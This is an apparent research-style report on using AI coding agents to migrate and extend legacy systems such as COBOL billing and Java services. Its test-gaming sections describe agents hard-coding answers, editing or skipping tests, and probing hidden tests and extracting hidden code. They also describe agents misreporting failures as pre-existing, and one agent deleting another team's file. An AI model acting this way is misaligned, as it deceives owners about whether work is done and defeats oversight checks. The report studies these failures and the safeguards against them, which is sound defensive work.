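In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same real work, and the organisation acts only on the old system's results until it trusts the new one. This tests the real database, the job schedule and the connections to other systems, which earlier methods usually replace with stand-ins. It comes last for this reason, even though a proof covers more inputs for the small piece of code it can handle.

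A simple formula shows how much a clean run is worth. If the new program gets a proportion p of bills wrong, the chance that n bills in a row all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a million bills without a mismatch, the phone company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three bills in a million are wrong. This assumes that faults occur at random and that future bills resemble the ones in the run. Faults tied to the calendar break the assumption, since a run from May to July doesn't test a price rise that happens every January. Organisations can rarely afford to run both systems for a whole year to catch such faults.

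Live transactional systems need extra care. If a customer withdraws £50, the new system must work from the same balance as the old one at the same moment, but it must not pay out a second £50. A team has to copy each request to the new system and block any action it takes that would affect the outside world. The factory's purchasing screens need the same treatment, or suppliers will receive every order twice.

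### Old errors that people depend on

All these comparisons treat the old program as correct, and sometimes it isn't. Ferenczi and colleagues use "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that contradicts the original design but has become part of the product. The bank's truncated interest may be an example, if the programmer meant to round and forgot. Other programs may now depend on the truncated figures, and accountants may have built their checks around them. A translation that corrects the error could make the month-end totals disagree.

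Fields that are too small cause similar trouble. If a COBOL program puts 105 into a two-digit field without checking for overflow, it can store 05, while a Python translation keeps 105. Blain's tool looks for outputs that could be too large for their fields, and found at least one in 167 of the 754 programs it could analyse. It doesn't take into account which inputs are realistic, so many of the overflows it flags may never happen. For example, a two-digit counter is harmless if the file never holds more than 99 records.

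Whoever is responsible for the result should decide which errors to keep, not an agent or the migration team alone. This could be the head of finance for interest or the purchasing manager for approvals, with legal advice if customers may be owed money. The migration team should present each case to that person, with examples and an estimate of how many people it affects.

Like the practitioner at Fowler's retreat, Ferenczi and colleagues would copy the old system first and restructure the new code once the team trusts it. Corrections can wait until then too. As long as the team makes no deliberate changes, every mismatch is a fault in the translation. If it corrects errors along the way, someone has to investigate whether each mismatch is a mistake or an improvement. Some errors cannot wait, such as unlawful overcharging. The team can then record the exception, the new expected result and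 who approved it, and adjust the comparison to match.

### Test gaming

Besides making honest mistakes, an agent can pass tests without doing the task they were meant to check. This is called test gaming, or reward hacking in most of the research. Suppose the bank adds a test requiring interest of £2.62 on £150.00. An agent could correct the rounding, or it could add a line that returns £2.62 whenever the balance is exactly £150.00. Both changes pass the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other forms, including editing the tests, changing the expected outputs and marking tests to be skipped.

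An agent that can see the tests may aim only to pass them, because they are a precise target and easier to hit than the real goal. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system, and could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the widest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up the test programs in a table and returned the stored answers.

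Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of gaming. An agent that honestly tried to connect the features but got it wrong would produce the same gap. The consequence for an owner is similar either way, because the visible tests make the program look more finished than it is.

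Instructions can also affect how often agents cheat on tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault. With no record of other agents' work to copy, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Among agents also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A migration can easily put agents in the same position, because a team that misreads an old business rule will write a test that a faithful translation fails.

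### FreshBrew and its safeguards

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence of gaming in migration. It tested agents on upgrading 228 open-source projects that worked on Java 8 but not on Java 17. The Java 7 service needs a similar upgrade. A migration counted as successful only if the new version compiled, passed all the original tests unmodified, and kept its line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) within five percentage points of the original.

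The coverage rule catches agents that delete awkward code or the tests for it, because either deletion usually means the remaining tests run a smaller share of the program. May and colleagues chose the limit after examining 50 attempts. Legitimate changes never lowered coverage by more than 2.5 points, while drops of more than five points always came from gaming. Many smaller drops also came from gaming, so the rule misses some cases.

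Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, succeeding on 52.3 percent of projects. It passed the tests on 63.2 percent, but about one in six of those failed the coverage rule. OpenRewrite, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules and is not meant to work unattended, succeeded on 7.0 percent.

In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude the two tests that failed. In another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it was skipped on modern versions of Java. A third case, with o3-mini, looks more like carelessness. The upgraded program could no longer create the component that tracks order shipments, but it caught and logged the error, so the test passed and the agent stopped. The drop in coverage exposed this case too.

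### How often agents cheat now

Those models are more than a year old. The best current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

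| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters, and Anthropic's Opus improved a good deal between versions 5 and 5.5. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The benchmark also counts behaviour other than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

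The rates may not apply to migrations, since none of the scenarios is known to be one. But even the lowest rate would matter in a large project. If an agent cheated on 0.8 percent of the 1,448 files in the Bun port, that would be about a dozen files, and nobody would know which ones.

### Hidden tests and independent checks

Hidden tests defeat the trick with the £150.00 balance. If a hidden test used a balance of £250.00, the gamed program would return £4.38 instead of the correct £4.37. Such tests are easier to create for a migration than for most software projects, because the team can run a working copy of the old program to get correct answers for as many new inputs as it wants. The team can even generate the tests after the agent has finished. If it shows the agent the tests that failed, those tests are no longer hidden, and the team should generate a new set for the next round.

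The hidden tests must also be kept where the agent can't reach them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Running the tests on a separate machine and reporting only the results would make such exploits much harder.

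Whatever does the checking also needs protection from the agents. In the American Express projects, agents could propose repairs, but fixed code ran the comparison, and a person reviewed any change to the stand-ins or the recording tools. Proofs need similar protection, because an agent that can edit a proof file might weaken the claim until it is easy to prove. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* prevents this by freezing the statement of the theorem and rejecting proofs with gaps or unapproved assumptions.

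A team can also plant shortcuts and check whether the agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in coding tasks, using a script to detect when an agent takes one. In a migration, the shortcut could be a file that appears to contain the expected bills but has a few wrong totals. If those totals appear in the new program's output, the agent has copied them.

A second model can review the code for cheating, and may do it well. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated too. Rejected work should therefore go somewhere other agents can't see it. The reviewer also needs expected answers from the old program or an expert, rather than from another agent's reading of the rules, as in AgentModernize.

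## Can agents add features to old code without breaking it?

Agents can now add most single features to modern, well-tested projects without breaking anything. They are less reliable when each change builds on the last, because they seldom notice their own mistakes. Researchers have hardly tested how well agents add features to legacy software.

In a migration, the old program's behaviour shows what the new code should do. A new feature has no such reference, so someone has to decide what the program should do in each new case, and everything else must stay exactly as it was. Adding a feature also differs from fixing a bug, where the agent can usually start from a visible failure. *RACE-Bench* (2026) explains that for a feature, the agent has to work out the new behaviour from a description and choose where the code belongs in the existing design.

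### Adding a payment method

Suppose the phone company wants to let customers pay by digital wallet. The COBOL billing system stores each customer's payment method as one letter: C for cheque, D for direct debit or K for card. The obvious change is to add W for wallet.

The wallet provider identifies each customer by a 36-character code, but the customer record only has room for a 16-digit card number. Because fields have fixed positions, lengthening the card number field would mean changing every program that reads the file. The company can avoid this by storing the codes in a new file and looking them up by customer number.

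The billing program may also have a rule, correct for decades, that handles direct debits, then cards, and treats everyone else as paying by cheque. Once the letter W appears in the file, wallet customers will receive bills with a cheque slip attached, and no program will report an error. Other parts of the system can also fail without reporting an error.

| Part of the system | What could go wrong | Test |
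|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Fields move, or old records become unreadable | Read every existing record with the old and new versions and compare each field |
| Billing run | Wallet customers get cheque slips | Compare their bills with examples that the finance department has approved |
| Monthly revenue report | The total adds up three payment methods and omits the fourth | Check that the total equals the sum of all individual payments |
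| Late-payment program | It looks only in the bank's file, so customers who paid by wallet get reminders | Pay a bill by wallet, run the program and expect no reminder |
| Files for the accounts system | The receiving program rejects the letter W | Load a file containing wallet payments into a test copy of the accounts system |

The old version can still supply most of the expected results. The team can run a month of stored call records through both versions with no wallet customers, and every output should match. It can then switch 100 customers from cheque to wallet and run the new version again. Only those customers' bills and payment records, and the totals that depend on payment method, should change. Any other difference is a regression. People need to write expected results only for the wallet payments.

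An agent asked to "add wallets" might change the billing program well but never open the late-payment program. General agents have missed callers in large COBOL applications, so the team should use a parser to list every program that reads the payment field and give the agent that list.

### How well agents do on modern projects

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed features from 24 widely used Python packages and asked agents to write the missing code. Some of the hidden tests check whether the feature works, and others check whether existing behaviour still works. An agent completes a task only if its code passes every test. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, completed 12.5 percent of 200 tasks. Opus 4.5 completed 11.0 percent, although it solved 74.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark made up mostly of bug fixes.

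Those models are now old, and newer ones do far better on single changes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 sequences of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. A request averages about 600 words of specification and 400 lines of code. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request, and never learns whether the hidden tests passed.

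On code known to be correct, agents completed about 95 percent of individual requests. They completed only 51 percent of the full sequences, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7 percent. Cuadron and Gupta blame mistakes that agents leave behind and then build on. But much of the fall comes from small risks adding up, as they did for the 72 instructions in the purchase requests. At 95 percent per request, the chance of getting all 20 right is

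0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

That is close to the 39 percent of sequences in which agents made no mistakes. Agents completed the other 12 percent by repairing their mistakes before the end. Unnoticed mistakes do make later failures more likely, since requests on broken code failed about twice as often as requests on sound code.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect when successive requests extend the same feature. It gave ten agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages, in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed 28.5 percent of whole features. They got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2 percent of the time after a successful stage and 22.6 percent of the time after a failed one. Opus 5.5 again did best, with 83.6 percent of first stages and 49.3 percent of whole features. A company that adds wallets, then wallet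 refunds, then automatic wallet payments should therefore check each addition before asking for the next.

### How often something else breaks

SWE-bench runs tests of existing behaviour, but its leaderboard doesn't show those results separately (*TDAD*, 2026). Four other benchmarks report regression figures, though each counts regressions differently.

Vibe Code Bench 1-100, a benchmark from Vals AI, gives agents a working web application and a long series of requests to change it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at launch, 28.53 percent. In 61 percent of first failures, the agent only got the new request wrong. In 14 percent it only broke something that had worked before, and in 25 percent it did both. Vals AI has since rewritten some ambiguous requests, so a few of the early failures may have been due to the wording rather than the agents. *TensorBench* (2026) tested changes to a framework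 for the numerical calculations used in machine learning.

| Source | Share with a regression | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | 23–43%, depending on the model | Sequences of 20 requests |
| Wang and colleagues | 5.5–20.5%, depending on the agent | Attempts at a whole feature, including failed ones |
| Vals AI | 39% | First failures only |
| *TensorBench* | 16–37%, depending on the model | Single changes |

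The ten models Cuadron and Gupta tested broke a working test in an average of 35 percent of sequences of requests. If the risk were constant, it would be about 2 percent per request. The broken test usually covered something the agent had added earlier, so the risk to the original code was lower still. The rate in *TensorBench* is many times higher. *TensorBench* tested older models, and its framework includes a compiler, in which one small change can affect almost every program compiled with it. A billing system with shared record layouts may behave more like the compiler than like a typical Python package.

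Wang and colleagues call regressions uncommon because only 3.3 percent of the attempts that produced a working feature broke existing behaviour. Among all attempts, 11.1 percent did. The higher figure is the relevant one for an owner who can't tell whether the feature works.

Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes another benchmark, EvoCode-Bench, in which regressions were the most common failure. Its tests accumulate from round to round, and some requests reverse earlier decisions, which creates more opportunities to break something. Real software owners also reverse decisions. If the company later stops accepting cheques, the agent will have to remove behaviour that older tests still require, and somebody will have to decide which of those tests no longer apply.

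### Mistakes that agents don't notice

Agents usually test their own work, but their tests are a poor guide to whether it is correct. In Wang and colleagues' study, 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 45.2 percent of those that ended with a failing self-test. As in AgentModernize, an agent that misreads a request can put the same mistake into both the code and the test.

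In 321 of the 367 stages where an agent's last test failed, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had checked this on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. Old systems often have tests that already fail, which makes the claim more believable. A team can settle the question by running every test before the agent starts and having the harness report only results that have changed.

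Asking a model to review finished code helped little. Cuadron and Gupta's model reviewers judged correctly 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Feedback from an outside test helped more. When agents learned only that a request had failed verification, and had one chance to repair their work, the share of completed sequences rose from 51 to 59 percent. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half if it named the failing test. But the repairs also raised the share of sequences with a regression by three to nine percentage points, so the team should rerun all the tests after each repair, not just the one that failed.

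### How unlike legacy code these projects are

Many of these projects are mature and have had many contributors, like old business systems, but they are easier to work on in most other ways. They run on an ordinary Linux machine, have tests written by their developers, and use languages that models handle well. The requests are also unusually clear. The specification in *FeatureArc* gives the names, constants and error messages that the agent must use, whereas a billing manager who wants wallet payments is unlikely to provide any of these.

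The benchmark by Tchourakov and colleagues contains tasks closer to the billing system. In one, the agent has to repair four modules and write a fifth for a COBOL application that calculates the daily charges for hired railway cars. The application must read packed decimal numbers and produce three files that are correct to the byte. Agents in that benchmark fixed most bugs in Java 7, but even there they struggled to build from a specification. Newer models would surely do better, but nobody seems to have published a test of current agents adding a series of features to a real legacy system. If the Java service has good tests, agents' results on it should come closest to those on modern projects.

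### Do agents make developers faster in mature code?

The first careful experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The study followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the result is out of date.

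METR, which ran that trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again measuring time per task (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Because both ranges include zero, AI may have had no effect on the time taken by either group.

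METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers kept the work best suited to AI out of the study. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure.

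A speedup may not bring an equal gain in value, since a developer may use the time saved on work that matters less. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

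Nobody seems to have published a randomised field experiment from 2026. Companies have records of their developers' work, but these are harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose core program dates from 2012. The company set out to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month, a measure of finished tasks that engineers could raise by splitting the same work into smaller changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change rose several times faster. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of this AI caused.

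An owner of legacy software may gain more than these studies suggest, because the developers in the studies already knew the code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises an earlier trial of 4,867 developers, which found an average productivity gain of 26 percent but little or none among senior developers who knew their code well. If nobody at the phone company understands the billing program, an agent could save weeks of reading, but it would also be harder for anyone there to judge whether the agent's change is right.

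### Change the old code, build beside it, or migrate first

The phone company could add wallets to the COBOL directly. This makes sense if the change affects few programs, the company can compare bills from before and after the change, and someone who understands billing can approve the results. It is also the natural choice if the system will soon be retired. Many owners used to avoid changing old code directly because few people could read it. Agents weaken that objection because they read COBOL well, but their record at writing it is less convincing.

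The company could instead build a separate wallet service in a modern language. The service would take the payment and pass it to the billing system in a form the old programs already accept, such as a card payment. None of the COBOL would have to change, but the revenue report would count wallet payments as card payments. If the finance department accepts that, this is probably the quickest and safest option.

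Agents favour this route because they are good at building small applications from nothing. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, they build web applications from specifications of less than a page. As of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark. Its applications passed an average of 83.52 percent of tests and cost about $22 each. The score isn't directly comparable with the 28.53 percent on Vals AI's benchmark of successive changes, but a gap that large suggests starting afresh is easier.

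A separate service works badly if the feature alters a calculation inside the old program. For example, to split one bill between a wallet and a direct debit, the company would have to change how the billing program records what each customer owes. Because new services are cheap to build, the company would also be tempted to build one for every request. Ten such services would mean ten more programs that depend on the old file formats, making the COBOL even harder to replace.

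Migrating first suits an owner who expects many more features, or whose old platform can't support the one it needs. The wallet provider's library might require a newer version of Java, for instance, in which case the Java 7 service needs its upgrade first. Otherwise, the decision depends mainly on how many features will follow:

Features needed to break even = cost of migration ÷ (cost per feature in the old code − cost per feature in the new code)

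Suppose migration costs $600,000, and a typical feature costs $40,000 in the old code and $10,000 in the new. Migration pays for itself after 20 features. If agents halve all three costs, it still takes 20 features. If they halve the cost of features but cut the cost of migration by 80 percent, it takes eight. So agents strengthen the case for migrating first only if they reduce the cost of migration by a larger proportion than they reduce the saving on each feature. They may well reduce the cost of writing the new code by that much, but the company must also pay to check the whole system and switch to it, which usually costs far more than checking one feature.

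Customers would also have to wait for the migration before they could pay by wallet. If the company can't wait, it should finish the feature before the migration starts, because adding it halfway through would create differences between the old and new systems that look like translation errors. The stored call records and bills that the team collects to protect the wallet change can later help test the migration.

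## Is code rewritten by agents easier to maintain?

The break-even calculation for the phone company assumed that a feature costing $40,000 in the old code would cost $10,000 in the new. A migration saves that much only if the new code is better structured, comes with useful tests and documentation, and has people who understand it. One of these can improve while another gets worse. For example, an engineer who knew Mistral's Fortran line by line would have to learn the tidier C++ from the beginning.

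No published study seems to have followed a migrated legacy system through years of maintenance. Most of the evidence comes from agents' work on modern open-source projects.

### A new language with the old structure

Suppose the billing program prices each call as follows, skipping customers whose accounts are suspended:

```
PRICE-CALL.
    IF CUST-STATUS = "S" GO TO PRICE-EXIT.
    MULTIPLY CALL-MINS BY RATE GIVING CHARGE.
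PRICE-EXIT.
    EXIT.
```

A literal translation into Java might contain this:

```
static String custStatus;
static int callMins, rate, charge, next;
...
case PRICE_CALL:
    if (custStatus.equals("S")) { next = PRICE_EXIT; break; }
    charge = callMins * rate;
    next = PRICE_EXIT;
    break;
```

Any Java programmer can read these lines, and they produce the same results as the COBOL. But any part of the program can still change `charge`, and `next` works like a GO TO.

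Suppose a programmer wants to replace this with an ordinary function that takes a customer, a number of minutes and a rate, and returns the charge. For a suspended customer, the old code skips the multiplication and leaves the charge from the previous call in place. Unless another routine clears it, the suspended customer is charged for somebody else's call. Returning zero looks right, but to know whether the old code does the same, the programmer has to check every routine that writes to `charge`, just as in COBOL.

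Rule-based converters tend to produce code like this. Language models usually write more natural code. *SEDCoT* (2026) rates their translations about as readable as human code, but reports that their accuracy drops severely on COBOL. A model's instructions can also lead it to keep the old structure. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes giving a model some COBOL, a map of its variables, and the exact inputs and output of the one Java method it must write. The method may read well, but the model cannot change the design around it.

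Tests that compare outputs can't detect the problem, because the literal version passes all of them. Vaughan (2026) describes a migration benchmark in which 30 runs would have passed if judged only on behaviour, even though the agents had not done the migration. Some agents returned the original code, some only renamed the files, and some wrote a thin layer that passed every call to the old code. An owner who wants better structure has to check for it separately.

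### How good is the code that agents write?

Vals AI's migration benchmark rates code for quality as well as accuracy. The quality rating is the average of scores for readability, documentation, file structure and use of the new language's normal idioms. Vals AI found that quality and accuracy are related, but that the models that pass the most tests don't always write the best-rated code. The quality rating covers only the command-line programs and leaves out the COBOL programs, where old structure is most likely to survive. It also doesn't measure how easily anyone could change the program afterwards.

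Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tested that more directly. They gave 20 models 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, agents had to take a project from one point in its history to another, on average 233 days and 71 changes later. One agent studied the failing tests and listed up to five requirements, a second changed the code to meet them, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. The score gives later rounds more weight:

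Score = Σ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ, with γ ≥ 1

Here aᵢ is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents had closed after round i. It is negative if the project passed fewer tests than at the start. An agent that makes good progress early but is later held back by its own code scores lower as γ rises.

Most models broke a working test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the developers' solutions. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that penalises complicated branching. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones consistently scored higher than their predecessors.

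A low score on this benchmark could mean that the agent wrote bad code early on, or just that the later requirements were harder. To separate the two, researchers have to give an agent the same task twice, once on code written by humans and once on code written by an agent.

### Does agents' code make the next change harder?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions it would change and had an agent rewrite them. If the new version passed the project's existing tests, an agent attempted the original task on both the human and agent versions.

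The agent did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four benchmarks, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about four points for bug fixes and eight for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The usual measures of complexity did not explain the drops. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors, which the existing tests had missed, explained them better.

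Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran a similar experiment on sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own. It solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on its own code, but two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier changes. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the agent had not already done the next task by accident. In those cases, the agent solved 2.7 points more tasks on its own code, with a plausible range from 0.5 points fewer to 6.1 points more.

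The two studies reach different conclusions about whether agent code that passes its tests still causes trouble, but in both, the trouble comes more from wrong behaviour than from untidy layout. A migration team can compare error handling and input checks with those in the old program and remove the differences before anyone builds on them. Structure may still matter more in a large system, since half of the projects in Pan and colleagues' study had fewer than about 1,750 lines.

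In both of those studies, agents made the next change. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which people extended, by hand, programs that other developers had written with or without AI assistance. The trial found no clear difference in how long the work took between the two groups of programs. The assistants were much weaker than current agents and did less of the work, so the result provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote alone.

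### What happens to agents' code over time

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines of code that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects over a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's, but bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49 percent higher rate (plausible range 5 to 112 percent). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's.

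These results depend heavily on how researchers measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Devin works more independently, and in 15 of 22 analyses across projects, developers appeared to change its code sooner than human code. That number fell to three when the calculation allowed for a single change affecting many lines in the same project. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on which changes they counted as corrections.

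How long code survives is a questionable measure of its quality. Lines may last because they are good or because people are afraid to change them, so the long survival of the phone company's COBOL doesn't show that it is well written.

Other studies count faults that automatic checkers can find. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 changes by AI tools in 6,299 projects. The tools removed slightly more code smells (signs of poor design, such as unused variables) than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Of all the problems the tools added, 22.7 percent remained at the end of the study. The study had no human comparison group, so it isn't clear whether people would have done better.

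Three further studies measured whole projects before and after they adopted AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied Cursor, an AI code editor, and found that projects sped up significantly only in the first two months. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studied coding agents and separated projects that had already used AI editors from those that had not. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared projects whose written instructions for agents were developed to different degrees.

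| Source | Projects | Rise in complexity | Rise in checker warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Adopted Cursor | 41.6% | 30.3% |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Agents were their first AI tool | 34.9% | 17.7% |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Had already used AI editors | 42.9% | 19.0% (not statistically clear) |
| *A Few Pages of Markdown* | Basic instructions for agents | 52.7% | 24.1% |
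| *A Few Pages of Markdown* | More developed instructions | 26.7% | 14.0% |

Duplicated code, a common worry about AI, did not clearly increase in either group of projects that adopted agents, but complexity clearly increased in every group. Good instructions may have halved that increase, though teams that write them probably also take more care in other ways. In a migration, the translation rules that keep agents consistent could also forbid new global variables and limit function length.

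### The work of reviewing

Agents can produce changes faster than people can check them. Epoch AI used models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an engineer without AI. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, Codex's main contributors made changes that would have taken more than 24 hours in total by these estimates, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

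*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level at the software company that tried to double its engineers' output. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. However, the share of changes that only undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

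AI reviewers have not clearly reduced the work of code review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers dealt with about 14 percent more comments per pull request and 10 percent more pull requests. One reason was that contributors submitted more changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational, found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up.

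Some results suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests change fewer lines than people's and are approved sooner. But quick approval can mean either that a change was clear or that nobody read it, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests are reviewed less often than people's, although the gap is narrowing. Skipping review seems to do harm. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-point rise in the share of changes that a project accepted without review was associated with about 6 percent more subsequent changes to agents' code, relative to human code.

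Migration makes the problem worse because a whole system has to be reviewed at once. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, 40,000 lines take five working weeks, and a program the size of Bun would take more than a year. The owner therefore has to choose which code people will review. That should include calculations involving money, and Patel and colleagues' results suggest it should also include input checks and error handling.

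### When nobody has read the system

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its software. Developers learn something about how code works by writing it, even if it's messy, but they can accept an agent's code without learning much. Some teams do this deliberately. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting code because it ran. One of them gave later bugs to the AI and then reran the regression tests.

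The owner of a legacy system may have little understanding of it left to lose. If nobody at the phone company has read the billing program for ten years, well-documented Java is an improvement even if an agent wrote all of it. The risk is greater if two COBOL programmers still know the system and are about to retire, because staff who know their way around the old code lose much of that knowledge when agents rearrange it. The company should have those two check the business rules together with the people who will maintain the Java.

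*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) warns that reading an agent's plausible explanation doesn't necessarily lead to lasting understanding, and recommends using code review to test comprehension. Before approving the pricing module, for instance, a reviewer could be required to explain, without an agent's help, what happens to a suspended customer. There is little evidence yet on how well such checks work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how well people understand particular programs.

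### Can agents maintain the code themselves?

If agents can maintain, document and test the code they wrote, it may matter less that people can't. Pan and colleagues' experiment supports this, since agents worked as well on their own code as on developers' code when their own code passed all the earlier tests. The small net reduction in code smells also suggests agents can do routine tidying. In Xia and Miller's data, agents already made nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines.

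Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to agents' code, whichever way they counted. Agents also added more security and correctness problems than they removed. An agent that has only the code can document what the program does but not always why. If a fault leaves a suspended customer with the previous call's charge, the agent could accurately document that behaviour, and the next agent might then preserve it as a rule.

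Agents therefore look capable of much of the routine work, provided that the team never leaves a test failing and someone can say what the business wants. Once the company switches off the COBOL, it can no longer run the old program to get the right output for a new input. Before then, it should generate and store far more test cases than the migration itself needs, including rare ones such as leap years and refunds to closed accounts.

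### Copy the old system or redesign it

If the new code copies the old program, the old program's outputs can be used to test it, but the new code also keeps the old global data, jumps and unused features. A redesign can remove all of these, but people must then decide which outputs are correct.

A team can restructure a program and still test it against the original, as long as the outputs stay the same. Mistral changed the structure and could still compare the C++ with the Fortran. The old program stops serving as an oracle only for behaviour that the owner deliberately changes. If the factory wants new approval limits but the same stock calculations, the team can still check those calculations against the old program.

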